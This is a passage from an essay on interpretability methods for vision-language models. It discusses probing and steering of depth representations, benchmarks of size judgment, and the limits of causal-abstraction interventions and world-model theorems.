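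The two results are compatible because the researchers varied the order of the options. When the mug is closer, the correct letter is A if the options are "A: mug, B: sofa" and B if they are reversed. A probe therefore can't identify the closer object from a state that holds only the letter, unless it is also given the order of the options. By this stage the model seems to have turned the comparison into a choice of letter.

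When the model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the one it is about to produce, so the probe could score well on those questions just by detecting the upcoming answer. The probe's accuracy alone therefore does not show that the model computes the correct letter and then overrides it.

### Writing depth back into the model

Zou and Marttinen next strengthened the depth signal to see whether the answers would improve. Their intervention, *write-back*, first used the probe's direction to read which object the model registered as closer. It then pushed that object's tokens along the direction and the other object's tokens the opposite way. It used no information about which object was really closer, so it strengthened the mistake when the readout was wrong.

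The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after write-back in four of the models.

| Model | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, height conflict | Photographs, size conflict | Photographs, height conflict | Photographs, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2 → 90.8 | 42.8 → 71.4 | 77.5 → 78.9 | 75.0 → 80.6 | 89.2 → 87.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.0 → 83.6 | 7.4 → 47.0 | 53.1 → 65.1 | 46.5 → 61.8 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
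| Gemma-4-12B | 43.2 → 51.8 | 34.0 → 37.6 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 39.6 → 38.2 | 85.2 → 78.4 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39.0 → 44.8 | 24.2 → 32.2 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 63.2 → 63.2 | 87.5 → 87.5 |

The gains in Qwen3-VL-8B depended on both the direction of the change and which tokens were changed. In the rendered scenes, pushing the objects' tokens in random directions barely changed accuracy, and reversing the push along the depth direction moved the answers the other way. Adding the depth direction to the last token, rather than to the objects' tokens, raised accuracy in height conflicts only to 47.6%. Giving the model a separate depth map raised accuracy to 51.8%, and telling the model to ignore size and height lowered accuracy to 36.0%.

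So in this model, a stronger depth signal in the object tokens shifts the answer towards the object registered as closer.

The connection is much weaker in Gemma-4-12B, although a probe reads depth there very accurately too. Write-back made this model worse on photographs, and most of its new errors in pairs without a conflict came when the readout had been correct. Write-back must therefore have done something besides strengthen a correct judgement of depth. Even in Qwen3-VL-8B, more than a quarter of the answers to height conflicts were still wrong after write-back, although the readout was almost always right.

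### Whether the model normally uses the signal

Zou and Marttinen describe the models as keeping useful depth information while other cues influence their answers more. On this view, depth always has some influence, and write-back lets it outweigh height. But write-back would also work if the depth signal normally had no effect on a model's answers and affected them only when it became unusually strong.

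Suppose the depth readout is 1 before write-back and 3 afterwards, and misleading height contributes −1 to a model's preference for the correct object. One model always adds half of the readout to this preference. Another adds only the amount by which the readout exceeds 1.5. A negative total gives a wrong answer.

| Model | Unedited | Depth strengthened | Depth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses depth | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
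| Uses depth only when it is strong | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |

Both models answer wrongly at first and correctly after write-back. Removing the signal would distinguish them, because only the first model's preference between A and B would change. Researchers should measure the effect on that preference, since the answer is wrong in both cases.

The second possibility could be true of Qwen3-VL-8B. In the rendered scenes, the vector added to each token was as long as the average token's activation in that layer, so the added signal was strong. The researchers had also chosen the layer and strength that best corrected conflicts in a separate set of examples. That is a sensible way to test whether the signal can drive the answer, but it favours settings in which the signal does.

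The unedited answers provide some evidence about whether the model normally uses the decoded depth. In the rendered scenes, its preference varied only weakly with the depth readout. On photographs, its preference followed the readout more closely, as we would expect if the model used the decoded depth. But photographs contain many cues to depth, and these could affect both the readout and the answer even if the model didn't use the decoded depth. In height conflicts, a model that always chose the lower object would score 0%, but Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.8%, so something besides height, possibly the decoded depth, influenced its answers.

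*When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* has the same limitation. The researchers wrote clean depth features from a vision encoder into the language model's first layer, and the model could then use them to answer. As the paper notes, this tests only whether the language model can use depth when someone supplies it in an accessible form.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, carried out a better test of normal use for left and right. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, then copied activations from the second run into the first. In a narrow band of middle layers, copying only the activations at the tokens for the objects' names changed the model's answer about left and right. This interchange intervention doesn't depend on an artificially strong signal.

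Kang and colleagues also extracted directions for an object's position in the image and used them to steer eleven models. Steering towards the wrong side reversed the models' preference between left and right in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. But in LLaVA 1.5, steering an object's height also changed whether the model placed it in front or behind. The paper is inconsistent about which end of the vertical scale goes with "behind", but either way the direction was not specific to height. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that models often mix height with distance. A direction labelled "depth" could also mix the two, so it matters that Zou and Marttinen trained their probe on scenes in which height did not predict depth.

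Zou and Marttinen compared only how strongly the model favoured "A" or "B" as its next token, and a large effect on the next token need not carry over to the full reply. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, which tested position rather than depth, Wang and Xu (2026) steered ten models towards a different quarter of the image. In Janus-Pro-7B, this switched the preferred next token to the new answer 40 percentage points more often than a random push did, but the accuracy of the model's full written answers did not change.

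### From distance to size

In all these experiments, the model had to judge depth or something close to it. To find out whether a network uses distance as an intermediate quantity, researchers would have to test it on a different judgment, such as size.

Some benchmarks test judgments of size, but they record only the models' answers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether 155 models treat objects as keeping their size, colour and shape when the view changes. The models averaged 58% on size, about the same on colour, and 72% on shape. Larger models did better on size, with the fitted trend rising from 58% at 10 billion parameters to 71% at 100 billion. *SpatiaLab* (2026) includes questions in which a nearby bicycle looks larger than a distant car. A model could answer these by estimating the two distances or by using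 the general knowledge that cars are larger than bicycles.

Illusions avoid this problem because the objects are only lines. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines lie across converging lines like railway tracks, and the upper one looks longer to people. The standard explanation is that the visual system takes the upper line to be farther away. *MindSet* (2024), a set of tests that compare networks with human vision, mentions an earlier study that found no such effect in the image classifier VGG-19. The network may not use depth to estimate length, or it may not have registered any depth in such a simple drawing.

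The closest test of how models judge size in centimetres is *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026). Twelve models estimated the dimensions of objects in photographs of everyday scenes, and the researchers compared the estimates with tape measurements. The best two models came within 10% of the true value on 30.8% of questions. ChatGPT 5.5 did so on 36.9% using only the wording of the questions, without the photographs, and a person looking at the photographs did so on 39.3%.

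Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from information about the usual size of each kind of object. When the researchers showed a different object from the same scene instead of the one they asked about, accuracy fell reliably in eight of the twelve models. Huang, Song and Liu (2022), in *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space*, had already found that networks trained to recognise objects encode an object's real size based on its shape rather than the size of its image. An observer could know an osprey's wingspan this way without estimating its distance.

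Meivar and colleagues also looked for signs of the size formula. They cut out each object, placed it on a grey background and compared versions at 1.4 times and 0.6 times its original size. A model that multiplied the visual angle by a fixed distance should have given an estimate 2.33 times as large for the bigger version, but none did. Enlarging the object left the typical estimate unchanged in all twelve models, while shrinking it changed the estimates of some models in no consistent direction. This rules out a simple readout of image size, but not the use of distance. With nothing else in view, a larger image of a mug may mean that the mug is closer, and a model that allowed for this would also give the same size.

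In their other test, the researchers applied lens distortion to the whole photograph, which disturbs the scene's perspective. Only one model became reliably less accurate under both kinds of distortion, and they conclude that the models make little use of the scene's geometry. But the distortion was mild. It moved a point at distance r from the centre to r(1 + 0.15r²), so a point at 0.5 moved only to about 0.52. A model that estimated distance from the scene might have arrived at almost the same distance as before. Training three of the models on size estimation made them more accurate, but not more sensitive to perspective or image size.

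Work on the order of processing is also inconclusive. *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines* reports that objects' real size appears later than their depth, both in the layers of networks and in human brain activity. A network would show this order if it computed size from distance, but also if it registered depth early, recognised the object later and then retrieved its usual size.

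None of these studies changes an internal state for distance and measures the effect on judged size. Zou and Marttinen's rendered scenes would suit such an experiment, because the shape of an unfamiliar solid doesn't reveal its size. Suppose one solid spans 0.08 radian at 3 m and another spans 0.06 radian at 5 m. The first is then 24 cm across and the second, at 30 cm, is larger. An experimenter could swap the model's depth states for the two solids without changing the image, then ask which solid is larger. If the model uses those states to judge size, it should now treat the first as 0.08 × 5 = 40 cm and the second as 0.06 × 3 = 18 cm, and switch its answer to the first. A model that compares only the sizes of the two images would choose the first solid both before and after the swap.

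## What a successful intervention does and does not prove

Suppose a vision-language model passes the test with the two solids. Whether this shows that the model uses distance depends partly on how the researcher found the depth states. A depth state is usually a pattern across many activations, so the researcher needs a *map*, a rule that translates between the activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. If researchers may use any map, almost any system will pass.

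### Free mappings, from stones to networks

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised this worry about computation in general. If a system implements a computation whenever someone can pair its states with the steps of the computation, far too many things compute. A stone warming in the sun passes through 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees. If we pair these temperatures with "angle 0.1 and cue 0.1", "distance 10 m" and "size 1 m", the stone has gone through the steps of a mediated judgement of size.

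The obvious reply is that nothing about the stone determines what would have happened if the angle had been 0.2. In 1996 David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition. The system must have a separate part for each part of the computation, and these parts must affect one another as the computation requires. To meet this condition, the stone would need a "distance" part that changes its "size" part when it is changed. Interchange interventions test for this kind of structure, so causal abstraction, which relies on them, seemed to avoid the objection.

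Sutter and colleagues proved that it isn't safe unless something restricts the map. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Every layer responds differently to different inputs, so it loses no information about them.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order.
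5. The network gives the right answers.

These are fairly mild conditions for a large network. When they hold, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network, at least for interchange interventions.

For example, suppose one layer of a network holds only the number of an entry in a lookup table for size, and the entries are in no particular order.

| Entry | Visual angle | Distance the cue indicates | Stored answer |
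|---|---|---|---|
| 4,217 | 0.1 | 10 m | 1 m |
| 883 | 0.05 | 40 m | 2 m |
| 6,050 | 0.1 | 40 m | 4 m |

A researcher whose map pairs every entry number with an angle and a distance can "copy the distance" from entry 883 into entry 4,217. The researcher uses the map to look up both entries, combines the angle from 4,217 (0.1 radian) with the distance from 883 (40 m), and converts the result back into an entry number, 6,050. The network then outputs 4 m, just as a network with a distance state would. But only the map contains the information about which entries share a distance. With a different map, the same network would appear to use the ratio of angle to cue.

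Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice. They trained a small network to take two pairs of items as input and output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm for this task compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, the network's agreement with this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. With flexible non-linear maps, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for networks with random weights.

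In another experiment, language models read an introduction that mentioned Juana and Kristi, then had to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm's only variable was the order in which the names recur. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the maps must have supplied the solution.

Agreement never rose above about 50% for an algorithm that begins the task with pairs by copying the first item. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. Agreement was also low when the test sentences contained names the map had not been trained on. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from some inputs and use it on others.

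Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for restricting maps. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant quantities linearly. Otherwise, researchers must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, as they did with probes.

### Implementation without much explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it is to implement an algorithm. On their view, explaining a system means knowing how it would behave if things were different, and even a strange map gives a researcher that knowledge. A researcher with the map for the lookup table can use it to make the network answer as if any object were at any distance. They are therefore inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm, though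 they add that a true claim of this kind may explain very little.

Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation also has to predict cases nobody has examined. Suppose a child can do the task with pairs when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child works by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also manage when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the state that seemed to represent sameness represents at most sameness of faces. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Jing Huang and others (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

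This requirement rules out the lookup table. If a network that uses one learns to use haze as a cue, it will need new entries that the old map does not cover. A network with a distance state could connect haze to that existing state, and the old map would still work.

But some bad maps do generalise. Suppose a layer holds the visual angle and the final size, which the network computed directly from the angle and the cues. Dividing the size by the angle gives a distance for any scene or cue. If the base photograph gives an angle of 0.1 and a size of 1 m, the distance is 10 m, and "setting the distance to 40 m" while keeping the angle means changing the size to 4 m. The network then outputs 4 m, but only because the researcher has overwritten its output. A theorist who fits a registered distance to a judgement of size does much the same thing on paper. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit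 with this structure, and acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't really implement the algorithm.

Requiring a linear map does not always help. If the layer stores logarithms to base 10, the base photograph gives −1 for the angle and 0 for the size, and a source with an angle of 0.05 and a size of 2 m gives −1.3 and 0.3. The logarithm of the distance is then the size value minus the angle value, which is 1 for the base and 1.6 for the source. A linear map can keep the angle at −1 and change the difference to 1.6, which makes the size 0.6, the logarithm of 4 m. A linear map restricted to rotating the space of activations gives 2 m here, which shows that the state already carries size.

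*Parasite Features* (2026) reports a similar problem in experiments. Linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one grammatical task, a flexible linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control the number of its verb. Restricting researchers to rotations would have a drawback too, because rotations failed to reveal meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

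As with registered distance, a second judgement can reveal the false distance. Overwriting the size should not change the network's answer about distance, but changing a distance state that both judgements use should change its answers about both size and distance.

### States that no input produces

Even with a sensible map, an intervention can put a network into a state it would never enter by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. Taking the first activation from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including interchange intervention along learned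 directions, produced states outside the natural range.

Moving a network's internal state away from the states that natural inputs produce is often harmless. It has no effect if the next layer is insensitive to the direction of the move. In other cases, it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three units that outputs "A" if any of them is active. Natural inputs of class A activate one of the first two units, and those of class B activate none. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes to the network's internal state. The output changes to "A", but for one kind of B input only the third unit is active, and no natural input activates that unit. The experiment seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises A, although the network never recognises natural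 inputs of class A in this way.

The altered state may also produce abnormal outputs only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the answer stays at "A" until a separate context value rises above 0.75, then switches to a third class that the network would not output for a natural input with that context value. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss the switch.

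The test that should yield 4 m carries this risk by design, because it combines the angle from one photograph with the distance from another. A network trained on pictures of mugs and chairs may never have processed an image of an object that spans 0.1 radian at 40 m. Even if it answered 4 m, we might then learn little about how it normally judges size. Strong steering, such as Zou and Marttinen's write-back of depth, carries the same risk.

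Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising maps that produce unnatural states. They compare each altered state with an average of natural states that have the same values for the algorithm's variables. For distance, the natural states would come from photographs of objects that actually span 0.1 radian at 40 m. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing agreement with the algorithm. In a simulated task, maps trained on this comparison alone also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures from natural states make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

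### Second routes and untested disagreements

An intervention that has no effect can be just as misleading. Suppose a network estimates distance once from texture and once from height in the image, and uses the smaller estimate to judge size. If both estimates are 10 m, changing the texture estimate to 40 m leaves the judged size at 1 m, because the network still uses the other estimate. The researcher may conclude that the network doesn't use distance, but changing both estimates to 40 m would have raised the judged size to 4 m.

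In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built networks that process images of three handwritten digits, one of which is a pointer. If the pointer is below 5, the network should report whether the left digit is at least 5; otherwise, it should report whether the right digit is. A separate subnetwork processes each digit and ends in a single unit, the digit's *percept*. Normally, the pointer's percept determines which of the other two percepts the network uses. In three "bypass" networks, they deliberately made this choice depend on a separate encoder instead, so setting the pointer's percept had no effect, although these networks still responded to the pointer.

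The study mainly concerns models that agree on every observation but disagree under intervention. In the observed images, digits of 5 or more were reddish and smaller ones greenish, so a network could succeed by using either shape or ink hue. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. Yet when the researchers edited a single digit, 26% of the networks' answers differed from those the shapes required. The networks had learned to use hue, which more images of the same kind would not have revealed.

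Khanzadeh and colleagues' method starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. It tries an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, discards those that predicted the wrong one, and repeats. It stops when the probabilities that the remaining candidates give to an answer would differ by no more than 0.05 under any permitted intervention. If the true model was among the original candidates, the remaining candidates' predictions are then accurate to within 0.05 for every permitted intervention, including untried ones. For a moderate range of changes to the image, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs in which the true model was among the candidates.

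No candidate was true of the bypass networks. In every candidate, the pointer's percept controlled the choice of digit, so the candidates did not differ on this point and the method gave no reason to test it. When the permitted interventions included setting that percept, 97% of runs over the widest range ended with a false guarantee. Twenty interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

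Similarly, a researcher who compares several algorithms that all include a distance state might find the best of them without discovering that the network bypasses that state. Some randomly chosen interventions would be a sensible precaution. The guarantees about recolouring and swapping digits were correct even for the bypass networks, so a researcher could know how a network would respond to every such change in its input and still be wrong about what happens inside it.

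### Whether competence requires a model

Some researchers hope to show from behaviour alone that a capable system must contain a model of its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. It concerns a world with finitely many states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can always see which state it is in, and can eventually get from any state to any other. It pursues goals that consist of up to n stages, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible chance. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

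√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.07. With 1,001 stages it is at most 0.02.

The method offers the agent a choice. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and that the agent has to press it 100 times. With its first action, the agent commits to one of two aims, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. An ideal agent chooses the more likely aim, which is "more than 29" when k is 29 and "at most 30" when k is 30. The agent's choice switches at 30, so an observer can infer a probability of about 30/100.

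The theorem establishes that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probability, but not that the agent has a state for the probability and consults it. An agent could make these choices with a short table that pairs every k up to 29 with one action and every k from 30 with the other. The theorem requires competence on only a small set of such goals, which makes it mathematically stronger but also keeps the table short. Richens and colleagues point out that they have proved the existence of a model in the agent's policy, "not its specific use".

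Li and colleagues also argue that it would be unhelpful to call a table of move sequences a model of noughts and crosses, even though a program could use it to predict every position perfectly. Similarly, an engineer could calculate the distance between the old rangefinder's windows from the marks on its scale, although the instrument doesn't represent that distance.

An agent that can handle a huge range of goals could hardly store a table for all of them, so efficiency is again a reason to expect something more compact inside the agent. But the theorem adds no information about what that is.

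The theorem also has little bearing on a single judgement of size. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals one step ahead, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Distance raises another difficulty because the viewer cannot observe it directly. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world and act partly at random. The extension assumes that the goals concern the hidden states, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a fielder whose only goal was to keep an angle's tangent rising steadily would not need to know where the ball was.

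Richens and colleagues also object to tests that interfere with a network's states. They argue that requiring an agent's behaviour to adapt consistently when its supposed model changes is close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This objection would apply to someone who took the consistency for granted, but an interchange experiment measures it. The result can be negative, as it was for most of the networks in which Kantamneni and colleagues tried to change w.

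### Content and the choice of map

Suppose that a distance state passes the intervention test with a simple map, that the map still works for new cues, and that judgements of both size and distance change as predicted. Geiger and colleagues would say that the state represents distance only if it carries information about distance, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent distance. A successful intervention is good evidence that the system uses the information, but it is harder to establish that the state can misrepresent distance.

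Suppose fog makes a network set the state to 15 when an object is 10 m away. If the object spans 0.1 radian, the network then computes its size as 1.5 m instead of 1 m. We could say that the network estimates distance and makes a mistake in fog, or that it computes a quantity Q, which equals the distance in clear air and 1.5 times the distance in fog. An algorithm with Q fits the network perfectly, and on that description the state is never wrong. To say that the network has misjudged the distance, we need a reason to prefer an algorithm that fits it less well.

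Geiger and colleagues suggest that the less accurate algorithm may be simpler, or that a larger system may treat the discrepancy as an error and tend to correct it. A realist such as Shea can build on the second suggestion. If feedback from failed reaches moves the foggy value from 15 towards 10, that correction is a fact about the system that favours distance over Q. A deflationist such as Egan could still call "distance" a gloss, citing Geiger and colleagues' view that claims about representation are closely tied to the aims of an explanation.

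If unrestricted maps let every algorithm fit every network, the realist's choice of a state to carry the content is arbitrary, and so is Egan's description of what the mechanism computes. Some philosophers propose to exclude bad maps by requiring that the states already have suitable contents. Egan cannot use this solution. Neither can a realist who wants the experiment to be independent evidence of content, because the choice of map would already assume that content.

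Requiring the map to be simple is a more neutral restriction. Linear maps are convenient, and they also match the first step of many layers, which is to take weighted sums of their inputs. Such a layer can compute in one step any quantity that a linear map can find in those inputs. Requiring a linear map therefore ties the restriction to what the network can use, and leaves less of the computation to the map.

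Whether a linear map finds a quantity depends on the network and on how the researcher expresses the quantity. If a layer stores 1/D, a linear map will find 1/D easily but not D, although a later process might still use that state as a measure of distance. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a way no linear map can separate, with the direction of a pattern indicating the symbol and its magnitude indicating the position. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. A linear map is therefore a reasonable first choice. If it finds no distance state, the researcher should examine what the later layers do with the activations before concluding that the network has none.
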